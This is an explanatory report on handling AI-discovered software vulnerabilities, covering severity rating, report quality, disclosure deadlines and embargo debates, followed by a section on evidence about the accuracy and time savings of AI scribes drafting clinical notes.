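A severity rating affects which work a maintainer does first and, from January 2027, how long Anthropic waits before publishing. An inflated rating can therefore distract a maintainer from a more serious problem and shorten the time for a fix. If the rating is too low, the maintainer may do routine work before fixing a dangerous flaw.

The coordinator has to choose whether to rate a flaw's severity by the worst outcome that is theoretically possible or by what an attacker could probably do to a typical installation. The worst outcome is easier to work out from the code alone, and using it tends to produce higher ratings. Judging what an attacker could probably do requires knowledge of how people use the software, which is why SRLabs advises against letting an AI system decide severity.

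A working exploit is the most convincing evidence that a flaw is real. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI scanner to investigate the kernel and sent 59 bug reports to its developers. The researchers demonstrated eight exploits that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine, so those flaws can't be dismissed as theoretical. However, exploits take skilled work to build and are dangerous if they leak, so a coordinator would normally build them only when a flaw's severity rating is both important and in doubt.

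Anthropic records up to three ratings for each finding, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer. These can differ in either direction, but maintainers gave lower ratings for both libexpat and the OSS Scanner batch. In that batch, the only finding rated medium was downgraded to low, and 40 of the 44 rated low turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, but before anyone has reviewed a finding, Claude's severity rating is usually the only one available. A serious flaw that Claude has underrated could therefore wait a long time among the 31,590 unreviewed candidates.

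### Writing the report

The maintainer needs enough detail to repeat the coordinator's test. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the affected component, the exact version, the smallest input that triggers the fault, the command to run, and the expected and actual results. Their data give some support for this advice. The odds of being judged valid were about a third lower for reports that did not identify the component (odds ratio 0.67), and were also lower for reports that left out the triggering conditions or the steps to reproduce the problem. Leaving out a summary made no measurable difference.

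AI can make a report look complete without making it more accurate. The researchers judged 51% of AI-involved reports to be of high quality, compared with 34% of the others. The difference shrank to about nine percentage points when they compared reports from the same project and quarter. Yet maintainers were no more likely to find the AI-involved reports valid. A report's polish is therefore weak evidence that the bug exists, and coordinators would do better to spend their time on the test than on the prose.

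AI-involved reports are also longer, with a median of 2,573 characters against 1,636 for other reports. Stenberg complains that the ones curl receives are too long, even when the problem is simple. An intermediary can help by shortening them, since several people on a security team may read each one.

Deciding whether to include the diagnosis is harder. A correct explanation of the cause can save the maintainer hours, but a wrong one can send them to the wrong part of the code, as the libexpat report might have done. Wrong explanations are common even when the bug is real. Across valid reports, including those made without AI, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes. Liu and colleagues suggest separating what the reporter observed from what the reporter or the model inferred, and labelling unverified claims as hypotheses.

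Labels do not help much if the whole report is a hypothesis. AI tools asked to find flaws tend to report them even when none exist, so their findings are often full of "might" and "could". Bourzikas, the security chief at the internet company Cloudflare, considers such hedging acceptable in a tool for exploring code but "ruinous" for a triage queue, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. The coordinator can check each uncertain claim once so that several maintainers do not each have to.

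A March 2026 report to OpenSSL shows how little a good report needs. The reporter disclosed using Claude and not being an expert in RISC-V, the type of processor involved. The report made the specific claim that a check for missing encryption keys was the wrong way round and that the code contradicted the comment beside it. The maintainer agreed, traced the mistake to copied code and promised a fix with tests.

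A report also needs a person who can answer maintainers' follow-up questions. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that many people now submitting reports lack the knowledge to help with these (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). At GitHub's Security Lab, a researcher checks every AI-found flaw before reporting it (Zorz, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, 2026), so at least one person there should understand each report.

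Reports without such a person may go unanswered. In Liu and colleagues' data, maintainers replied to fewer than one in five AI-discovered bugs within a month. Of the 160 that projects closed within 90 days, 96 never got a clear verdict, and 71 of those 96 had no follow-up comments. The researchers suspect that maintainers see little reason to investigate when nobody has suffered from the bug and nobody seems to stand behind the report. Some maintainers may also have been too busy.

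### Results from carefully checked reports

In November 2026 GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, published the results of a pilot that applied most of this procedure. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. The pilot's scanner, codenamed MDASH, is the one FORGE Lab used on the Linux kernel. It draws on research by Team Atlanta, several of whose members joined Microsoft. The team was a finalist in a competition for AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities.

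The pilot changed the order of the steps. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates first, then seven FORGE Lab researchers verified the remaining findings by hand and worked out a specific fix for each, according to the Taiwanese news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026). This order makes sense with thousands of findings because removing an obvious repeat takes less time than reproducing it. Duplicates that look different will still get through until someone works out their cause.

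Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, fewer than one finding in twenty became a report. The manual checks averaged about two days and 16 or 17 reports per project. If one person did them, they had roughly an hour per report and no time left to read hundreds of rejected findings. Unless several researchers worked on each project at once, most findings must have been rejected before the manual stage. The pilot's filter was therefore strict, and the count of 99 good reports does not show how many real flaws it discarded.

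The pilot went well for the maintainers who received the reports. By 15 November they had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. A maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, said that it normally took 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting a repair, and that the verified reports with suggested fixes were much more efficient.

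The share fixed in the pilot was 56%, more than four times the 12% for Anthropic's reports, but the two programmes are too different to compare fairly. All six projects in the pilot had received support from GitHub's fund for open-source security, and every report included a proposed fix. Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects, some of which may have nobody available to read them.

Liu and colleagues also tried their own advice on 53 bugs they had found with AI. Submitters reran each reproducer on the latest version of the software, and internal reviewers then checked whether the harness misused the library. Each report named the affected component, gave the exact commands and disclosed the use of AI. The submitter stayed responsible for answering questions.

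Maintainers accepted 37 of the 53 reports (69.81%) and rejected two, while 14 had no clear verdict. One rejected report described a weakness the maintainers did not think worth fixing. The other described failures that occurred only with special error-detecting tools switched on.

The researchers compare their 69.81% with the 25.51% of AI-discovered bugs that maintainers confirmed in the main dataset. This comparison makes the procedure look better than it is, because all 53 bugs came from fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. Each bug therefore came with an input that triggered it. In the main dataset, only about 4% of AI-discovered bugs came from fuzzing, and most came from reading code or from unknown methods.

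Maintainers judged 95% of the researchers' reports valid, against 73% of other fuzzing reports that received a clear verdict, which are a fairer comparison. The difference is still encouraging, but the experiment had no control group of similar bugs reported without the extra checks, and the researchers know more about fuzzing than most people who file bug reports. The experiment therefore cannot show which checks helped, or how well they would work for flaws that cause no crash.

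Flaws still need to be repaired after they are checked. 商傳媒 reported that a maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, considered the repairs the hard part.

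## Handing security findings over at a usable pace

A confirmed finding still has to reach someone who can fix the flaw, in a form they can use and at a time they can deal with it. The coordinator and the maintainer can settle much of this in their first few messages.

### First contact and scope

In a large project, even finding the right person to contact takes some work. Linux kernel developers want reporters to write to the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel, and they provide a script that looks up the addresses. Their rules, in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, also call for reports in plain text. The developers may abandon a report if the sender cannot discuss it.

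The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends that maintainers acknowledge a report within a few days, even if nobody has assessed it yet. A one-line reply is enough to stop Anthropic's 15-day countdown (30 days for reports sent before 2027) to calling in an outside coordinator.

Next, the two sides can agree on which code to examine, who will write the fixes and how many findings the project can take at once. Patch the Planet, the programme that OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched in June 2026, begins each engagement this way. Maintainers say which parts of the code have had little attention and choose the help they want, such as checking findings, writing patches or improving automated tests. A Trail of Bits engineer then spends a week on the code.

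The conversation also improves the findings. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical without guidance. The security documentation for pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, greatly reduced false positives in that project. Most small projects have no such document, so the coordinator has to ask for the same information.

### Report, test case or patch

A coordinator can send a written report alone, add a test case that triggers the flaw, or add both a test case and a tested patch. Each addition takes the coordinator more time but usually saves the maintainer some.

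A report alone can be enough when the maintainers know the code well and have time. During the first week of Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits privately reported a cluster of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours. A ready-made patch would have saved them little time, and they would still have had to review it.

For most findings, a test case is worth the effort. According to the PHP Foundation, many maintainers accept a report only once they have a test that fails. The same test later shows whether the repair worked and reveals the bug if it returns. But running a stranger's test case is risky, because it is designed to break software and a maintainer's computer holds the passwords and keys needed to publish new versions. The foundation therefore tells maintainers never to run one outside an isolated environment,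 and it gives the same warning about crafted images and documents. A coordinator can help by sending a small test in readable source code. The kernel developers refuse test programs sent only in compiled form.

A tested patch can save the most time. The kernel developers want one even if it turns out to be the wrong fix, because it helps them understand the bug. Torvalds made the same request in May, in a message quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). But a patch can fix the vulnerability and break something else. Trail of Bits has since published a tool that checks AI-written patches for such side effects, so the problem must be common enough to need one.

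A patch seems to help more when its author knows the project well. One Patch the Planet participant said the patches needed only minor tweaks, whereas the curl team had to write many of the fixes for its OSS Scanner findings itself. A coordinator who has not talked with the maintainers would probably spend their time better on a good test case than on a speculative patch.

### What Patch the Planet delivered

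Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before submitting it. They reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates, compared each finding with the project's documentation and corrected its severity. In the first week, they opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 public issues across 19 projects. Maintainers merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix.

These figures don't measure how many flaws were repaired, because they leave out private reports, where the more serious flaws would normally go, and include work that has little to do with vulnerabilities, such as a clearer confirmation message for administrators of PyPI, the Python package index. Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions were not bug fixes. The extra work may well be useful, but the same few maintainers have to review it.

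By early November the programme covered 72 codebases, and the bottleneck had moved to producing patches. Trail of Bits listed 2,055 issues found and reported, but 1,376 of them (67%) did not yet have a patch, although the programme had promised "patches, not just findings". Maintainers had merged 472 of the 679 existing patches, or about 70%.

The organisers publish nine comments from maintainers, all favourable. One maintainer said the reports were better than every other report the project had received that year. Another praised the findings and said, "It will take us a while to get through them all." A third project now has hundreds of actionable bug reports. Because the organisers chose these comments, we can't tell from them how many maintainers were delighted. The results were less flattering at curl, one of the first participants, where the team was soon treating only one of its 22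 issues as a confirmed vulnerability.

### Setting the pace

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update from May 2026 reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Others wanted findings straight away, without an outside check, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these by then.

Anthropic did not explain why some maintainers wanted unchecked findings. One reason may be that the outside firms check serious findings first, so a project that wanted to hear about its minor bugs might have waited a very long time. That would fit Anthropic's figures, which show that Claude had rated only 175 of the 1,129 unchecked findings (16%) as high or critical, compared with 27% of all its candidates at the time. A well-staffed project may also be able to judge a finding faster than an outsider who first has to learn the code.

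A project can choose between checked and unchecked findings by trying a small batch. It could take ten unchecked findings, count how many are worth fixing by its own standard, and record the hours spent. If most are worth fixing and the team still has time for the repairs, an outside check would mainly add delay. If false findings use up the time for repairs, the project should ask for checked ones. If there are too many real findings to fix, checking will not help much and the sender has to slow down.

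The number of findings to send at once depends on how fast the project fixes bugs. Anthropic reported in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. A project that can work on three such bugs at a time would finish 1.5 a week, or about 19 in 90 days but only six in 30. A sender that plans to publish after 30 days should therefore have no more than about six serious findings open with that project. Even six may be too many, because the average can only include the 75 bugs that had been patched by then, out of 530 serious ones reported, and so leaves out the slowest repairs.

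Findings that a sender holds back can wait a long time. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated in the spring that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at the pace of its first 60 days, assuming the models found nothing new. By November the models had added about 15,000 candidates, while the number of findings reported had risen by about 3,500. If a project can take only six findings, the sender should at least send the six most dangerous. If attackers exploit one of the others, that finding should move to the front of the queue.

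### Deadlines and publication

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains why the company is shortening its 90-day disclosure window. The old period was based on the assumption that a second person was unlikely to find the same flaw within months, but Anthropic now sees this happen more often as models improve. The company also argues that models can speed up repairs. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws whose repair requires changing a technical standard.

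Anthropic has not enforced the existing deadline strictly. It still has unpublished reports of serious flaws that it sent to maintainers more than 90 days ago, and it is now giving those maintainers 30 more days. The new policy excludes findings that no human has reviewed, and the company did not say which deadline applies to them (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). A project that asks for unreviewed findings should settle the deadline before the first one arrives.

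OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. The company usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer does not act. Having no deadline is easier on a slow project, but it makes it harder for the software's users to predict when they will hear about a flaw.

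A deadline that starts with the report doesn't count the time before it. According to Anthropic's record, the libexpat flaw was patched 91 days after it was logged, but roughly two months passed before the report reached the maintainer, who then needed about a month or less. Someone else could have found the flaw at any time in those 91 days, so senders who want to reduce that risk also need to shorten their own queues.

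For the day of publication, the PHP Foundation advises maintainers to merge the fix, release the new version, publish the advisory and only then announce it. The advisory should follow the release within hours, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Skipping the advisory is worse than delaying it, because automated tools then can't warn users about the flaw.

As part of the follow-up, the coordinator tests the released version and reads the advisory. In April 2026, GitHub changed the list of affected versions in an advisory for PHPUnit, a testing tool. Composer, the program that installs PHP packages, blocks any version on such a list, so overnight no older version of PHPUnit could be installed, including versions that had never had the flaw.

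### The 2026 dispute over secrecy

In the spring of 2026, maintainers began to disagree about whether to keep AI-found flaws secret. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, raised the question on oss-security, a public mailing list. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) gave three reasons for publishing reports of these flaws as soon as they arrive. The projects had so many private reports that people were accidentally breaking embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy. Developers were also giving embargoed details to public AI services while writing fixes, and those services might learn from them. Finally, a public report would let far more people help.

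Stanley relayed the answers of colleagues who preferred embargoes. Some AI providers promise in corporate contracts that the model will not learn from the customer's prompts. New material takes about six months to get into a public model, longer than the projects' 90-day maximum embargo. AI searches also take time and money, so a flaw that one person found with AI is not necessarily trivial for everyone else to find. Stanley decided to keep embargoes but avoid unnecessary ones.

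On 6 May, Torvalds proposed a simpler rule that would treat any security bug found with AI as public. He reasoned that if one person can find a bug with ordinary AI tools, others can too, so the bug is not secret. Keeping it on a private list also leads to more duplicate reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, agreed after two months of duplicates.

Under a compromise the kernel developers adopted, reporters send AI-found bugs to the maintainers and a public list but keep the reproducer private unless a maintainer asks for it. The developers' reason is that, in their experience, several researchers find such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, also worried that maintainers who had never received a security report might have to face an intimidating machine-written one alone.

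Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that a bug anyone could find is still different from one everyone has heard about, because publishing it draws attackers to something that perhaps only a few people knew. Peisach asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains a finite number of bugs. On oss-security, Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied to a similar objection that secrecy has drawbacks too and can delay the patch. Bachmeyer suggested treating duplicate reports as a sign that a flaw is already half public and the project should drop the embargo.

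### Both arguments on a timeline

Suppose a maintainer receives a report on day 0 and needs F days to release a fix, while attackers independently find such flaws at a constant rate λ. Attackers would know half of the flaws after about ten weeks at a rate of 1% a day, or after one week at 10% a day. If the report stays private until the fix is released, the expected number of days on which an attacker knows the flaw and users have no fix is F − (1 − e^(−λF))/λ.

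If the maintainer publishes the report on day 0, users are exposed for F/2 days, assuming that attackers can use the report immediately and that outside help halves the F-day repair time.

| Repair time in private | Rate of rediscovery | Exposed days if private until fixed | Exposed days if public at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1% a day | 0.9 | 7 |
| 14 days | 10% a day | 6.5 | 7 |
| 90 days | 1% a day | 31 | 45 |
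| 90 days | 10% a day | 80 | 45 |

Immediate publication is clearly better only in the last row, where attackers find the flaw quickly and the repair is slow. Even that row overstates its advantage, because a day when one attacker knows the flaw counts the same as a day when thousands do. If publicity does not speed up the repair, immediate publication is worse in every row.

The length of the disclosure window makes no difference to the 14-day repair, which is finished before either deadline, but it matters for the 90-day repair. With slow rediscovery, a 30-day deadline reduces exposure only if it brings that repair forward from day 90 to before about day 57. With fast rediscovery, almost any speed-up reduces exposure. Anthropic's shorter window therefore relies on deadlines making slow projects faster, which they often won't do if a project is slow because it has too few people.

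Nobody in the dispute has measured λ. Duplicate reports suggest that it is high for the Linux kernel, which many people are scanning with similar tools, but attackers may search differently from the people who report bugs. The rate could be much lower for a little-known library. This favours Bachmeyer's suggestion, with a private start that ends early if a second, independent report arrives, because a duplicate is one of the few signs of rediscovery that a maintainer can see.

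The timeline also depends on a private report staying private. In May, someone broke the embargo on Dirty Frag, a Linux kernel flaw, after seeing the change that fixed it. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability embargos are dead*, notes that others had spotted the change even earlier. In October, details of two serious PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, leaked a day before the fixed versions came out on the 21st, according to The Hacker News. The finders had planned to publish on the 22nd. Because the fix was almost ready, the leak probably left users unprotected for about a day. A leak on day 5 of a 90-day repair would have been much worse.

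Attackers can now act on a public patch very quickly. Willison relates that in August Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, shared a fix for discussion and saw probes for the flaw on a website within about ten minutes. According to a passage quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could also find the exploit from a rough idea of the problem. This weakens the kernel's compromise, because withholding the reproducer helps only if attackers cannot make their own, and a clear public description may be all they need. Preparing the fix in a private copy of the code, as the PHP Foundation advises, is safer but gives up the outside help that Stanley wanted.

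### Approvals that expire when the evidence changes

A handover can also go wrong when someone acts on an old decision. A reviewer might approve a private report, and a colleague might later treat that as permission to publish. Or the maintainer might correct the diagnosis after someone has approved the advisory.

*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) proposes a system called FedTrust-CVDv2 to prevent this. It stores a digital fingerprint of the evidence for each version of a case. A named person then approves one action for one audience, with an exact text and an expiry date. If the evidence, text or audience changes in any way that matters, the approval lapses and someone has to review the case again. AI tools may summarise evidence and draft repairs, but they cannot sign approvals.

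Each action has its own requirements:

| Action | Evidence needed | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the maintainer | Credible observations, with uncertainty labelled | A responsible human reviewer |
| Telling another organisation | A reason to think it is affected, and a verified contact | A delegate of the vendor or coordinator |
| Public advisory | Reviewed text and current evidence, with control tests or a recorded exception | Designated human signers |
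| Entry in the CVE catalogue | An accepted record and a public reference | The authorised CVE body |
| Emergency notice | A credible urgent signal, with limited detail | The person on call |

The low bar for a private report lets the maintainer hear about a flaw before anyone has a patch. For the strongest evidence, separate organisations rerun the test. The test must trigger the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in a harmless comparison or, if a fix exists, in the fixed version. This would catch many faulty harnesses, since one that crashes everything would also crash the harmless comparison.

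Syed and Khan tested the approval rules on 675 artificial cases. The program accepted all 25 valid cases and rejected all 650 invalid ones. Removing any one safeguard let through between 25 and 75 invalid cases, so each safeguard caught cases that the others missed.

The test shows that the program follows its own rules. Its 675 cases are 25 near-copies of each of 27 situations, so they cover less variety than 675 distinct cases would, and each invalid situation contains a single mistake that Syed and Khan had planned for. They used no real vulnerabilities, maintainers or reviewers, so the results give no indication of whether the system would prevent leaks, speed up repairs or win maintainers' trust. The PHP maintainers did not use the system for PHP2Shell, and Syed and Khan do not claim that it would have stopped the attacks that began before publication.

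The demand on reviewers' time could be the biggest obstacle, because every important change to a case sends it back to a person, and Anthropic alone has reported more than 5,000 findings. Syed and Khan propose a trial on real cases that would measure reviewers' time as well as errors. A small team could try the central idea without the cryptography by writing on each approval which version of the evidence it covers, who may receive the text and when the approval expires.

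## Reviewing AI-written clinical notes

A clinician has one advantage over a software maintainer because the clinician was present for the events in the report. But a maintainer can rerun a crash, whereas a clinician can't repeat a visit and must rely on people's memories, and perhaps a recording, to check what was said.

Clinics write and check notes in three ways. A human scribe can write the note, an AI scribe can draft it for the clinician to check, or a human scribe can correct the AI draft before the clinician signs it. Vendors sell the third arrangement as a hybrid service. In the second, the clinician also does the intermediary's work, as the maintainers of small software projects often do.

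### One visit under each arrangement

Suppose a patient comes in with a sore wrist after a fall and mentions that ibuprofen gives them hives. The clinician suggests a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, but immediately decides against it and fits a wrist brace instead. Nobody tests the feeling in the patient's fingers. A bad note might leave out the allergy, report normal feeling in the fingers and say that the spica was fitted.

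The splint error comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes. Two of them recorded a thumb spica splint that the clinician had just ruled out aloud.

A human scribe in the room would see the brace go on and could ask about anything unclear. The scribe would have little reason to record a test that never happened, unless the clinic's template fills in normal findings by default. The scribe could more easily miss the allergy, because they may still be typing about the fall when the patient mentions it. The clinician then has one chance to notice the omission before signing.

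A clinician who checks an AI draft alone has to catch all three errors. Reading closely, soon after the visit, the clinician should recognise the wrong splint and a finger test that was never done. The note may even contradict itself, as some did in the audit, with a spica in one section and a brace in the plan. The missing allergy is harder to catch because no sentence in the draft is wrong. The clinician has to remember it unprompted, perhaps after seeing several other patients.

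In a hybrid service, the scribe's usefulness depends on having the recording or transcript. With only the draft, the scribe could notice the contradiction about the splint but could not know about the allergy. The transcript would let the scribe correct both. Even then, the scribe could not tell whether the clinician did the finger test, because clinicians often examine people without describing what they are doing. The scribe has to ask the clinician, since deleting the line may remove a true finding.

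### How much time each arrangement saves

Two studies in emergency departments compared human and AI scribes directly, and human scribes saved physicians more time in both. The larger one, described in Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden*, covered more than 198,000 visits at four sites. Compared with visits without a scribe, human scribes cut median documentation time by about 3.3 minutes per note and AI scribes by 1.6 minutes. Neither type of scribe helped physicians see more patients per hour.

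The study was retrospective, so the physicians who used each kind of scribe may have differed in ways that affected their speed. Physicians used AI scribes in only 4.3% of the visits, or roughly 8,500.

The other study was a pilot at the Mayo Clinic with five physicians, all early adopters, and 710 visits. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Scribes in the Emergency Department*, Morey, Jones and colleagues (2026) report that physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section per adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. For children, the times were 3.5 and 1.6 minutes. The gap of about two minutes is close to the 1.7 minutes in the larger study, which is somewhat reassuring given the pilot's small size. Physicians also contributed about 60% of the text in the AI-assisted notes, twice their share with human scribes.

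Randomised trials have compared AI scribes with usual practice, but not with human scribes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two AI scribes or to usual care for two months. Physicians assigned Nabla reduced their time in notes by 9.5% relative to usual care, while those assigned Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Physicians used the products in only about 30% of visits, so the saving in visits where they used Nabla may have been considerably larger.

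A second trial, published in the same December 2025 issue of *NEJM AI*, used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the software but start dates are assigned at random. Sixty-six practitioners in two states began in three groups, six weeks apart. With the AI scribe, they spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. They also reported less exhaustion, though they knew when they had the software.

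In slides from a January 2026 talk, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, trial leaders Afshar and Baumann (2026) show that the saving in note-writing time remained after extreme values were removed. However, the apparent saving of half an hour of after-hours work shrank to about 11 minutes a day and was no longer statistically significant.

Observational studies also suggest modest time savings. Mass General Brigham describes a study at five health systems that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,770 who did not. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, but their after-hours work did not change. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that physicians spent about 73 fewer seconds documenting each visit when they used an AI scribe.

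In all these figures, time spent checking drafts reduces the measured savings. A clinician who signed every draft unread would save the most time, and the note would look like a success in a study that measured only minutes. Some of the extra time that the Mayo physicians spent on AI drafts presumably went to correcting them. The time savings therefore need to be read alongside evidence about errors.

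### Errors in AI drafts

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, sorted the physicians' complaints into four types:

| Type of error | Drafts affected, of 356 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
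| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | The draft leaves out something the physician would have written |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | The draft contains something that nobody discussed |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | The draft misattributes or wrongly includes something said in the visit |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | The draft could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group |

Physicians had no complaint about 68% of the drafts. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another wrongly listed diabetes as a patient's diagnosis. If the same rate applied to all 7,545 drafts, about 400 would have contained such an error.

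The true rate could be higher or lower. The physicians were volunteers, and most rated fewer drafts than the organisers had asked for. Each judged notes from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, so if they had forgotten something the draft left out, they would not have counted the omission. They also seem to have differed in how much they corrected. On average, one physician changed 1.9% of the AI's words and another changed 69.3%. Of the 960 notes with detailed editing data, physicians left 15% unchanged, though many of those may have needed no changes.

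A larger set of tools did badly in a simulation for the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for American veterans. Ashok Reddy and colleagues published the results in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to UW Medicine. The clinicians' notes scored higher in every case and, as Federal Practitioner reports, in all ten areas the raters considered, including accuracy and thoroughness.

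For a visit about back pain, the clinicians' notes scored an average of 43.8 out of 50, and the AI scribes' notes averaged 20.3. The gaps were especially wide for recordings with background noise or a speaker in a medical mask. However, the clinicians were writing outside a working clinic, and none of them was a professional scribe. The AI notes were also unedited drafts, so the study does not test the review that is supposed to follow.

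The scoring form is another weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of 220 emergency department notes in which pairs of ratings on the original version of this form barely agreed (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect). A gap of 23.5 points is too large for inconsistent ratings to explain. But the Mayo pilot used the same form and found AI notes for children worse by less than one point, which is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

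In their own audit, Fox and colleagues looked for particular errors instead of scoring whole notes. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three products, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of two models then tried to refute each one that looked important. At least one error survived this check in 177 notes (31.3%).

The largest group of errors involved allergies and medicines. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two products wrote up telephone calls as if the clinician had examined the patient. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product wrote "Gemzar" instead, the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

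The products had no access to patient records, which would have supplied names in many real clinics. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The consultations used actors or scripts, and the audit had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI scribes make more mistakes than the people they replace.

Fox and colleagues suggest that clinicians check a few things closely before signing: allergies and medicines, examination findings, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the clinician gave aloud, and plans recorded as already carried out. In our wrist example, a clinician following this list would check for all three errors. The list would help most with the allergy, because the clinician would be looking for something that may be missing.

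An error rate can also go out of date. Afshar and Baumann point out that a vendor can change an AI scribe without warning, so the product in week 15 may not behave like the one in week 2. None of the products in the audit came with a version number that would have revealed such a change.

### Why the audit's figure ranges from 28% to 97%

The audit's panel was instructed to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. To test how much this mattered, Fox and colleagues had one of the models review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors, under a lenient instruction. This told the model to keep any possible error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and model stayed the same.

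| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

The percentage of notes with at least one confirmed error rises to nearly 100% when a reviewer accepts four in five possible errors, because each note had about 11 of them. Under the strict instruction, the full panel confirmed errors in only a minority of notes, although GPT-5.5 alone did so in more than half.

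The strict panel confirmed 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, since it could argue that the information was still in the note. The lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%, since most people would want the text moved. The curl team faced the same difficulty with OSS Scanner's findings, most of which were real bugs but not vulnerabilities.

Neither end of the range is the true error rate. Two clinicians checked samples of the strict panel's findings and upheld 32 of 33, so probably few of the errors behind the 31.3% figure are false alarms. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected items they saw to be genuine errors, so the strict figure probably leaves out many errors that clinicians would recognise. This evidence is limited, however, because the two clinicians accepted nearly every item they were shown.

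The standard also affects which errors seem most common. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in several earlier studies with human reviewers, but only 23.1% in the audit. The strict panel confirmed 24.6% of suspected inventions and just 6.1% of suspected omissions. Proving that a missing fact belonged in the note is much harder than showing that a statement has no basis in the transcript. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis.

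The lenient standard better indicates how much editing a clinic's drafts need, and the strict one how often a draft contains an error that is hard to dispute. A vendor's error rate is of little use unless the vendor says which standard it applied.

None of these studies measured the errors left after a clinician had reviewed and signed the note. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who led an earlier study of AI scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on edited notes. This gap is serious because regulators rely on the clinician's check. In Great Britain, for example, software that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device.

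### Evidence for the hybrid service

There is very little independent evidence that a hybrid service produces more accurate notes than a clinician checking an AI draft alone. The main study of a hybrid did not measure accuracy. In the second half of 2024, it followed 66 primary care clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital who chose to take part, out of 181 eligible. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports that their after-hours work rose by 32.1% by day 10 but was 41.7% below its starting level by day 50. The odds of a note staying open for at least two business days fell by about two-thirds.

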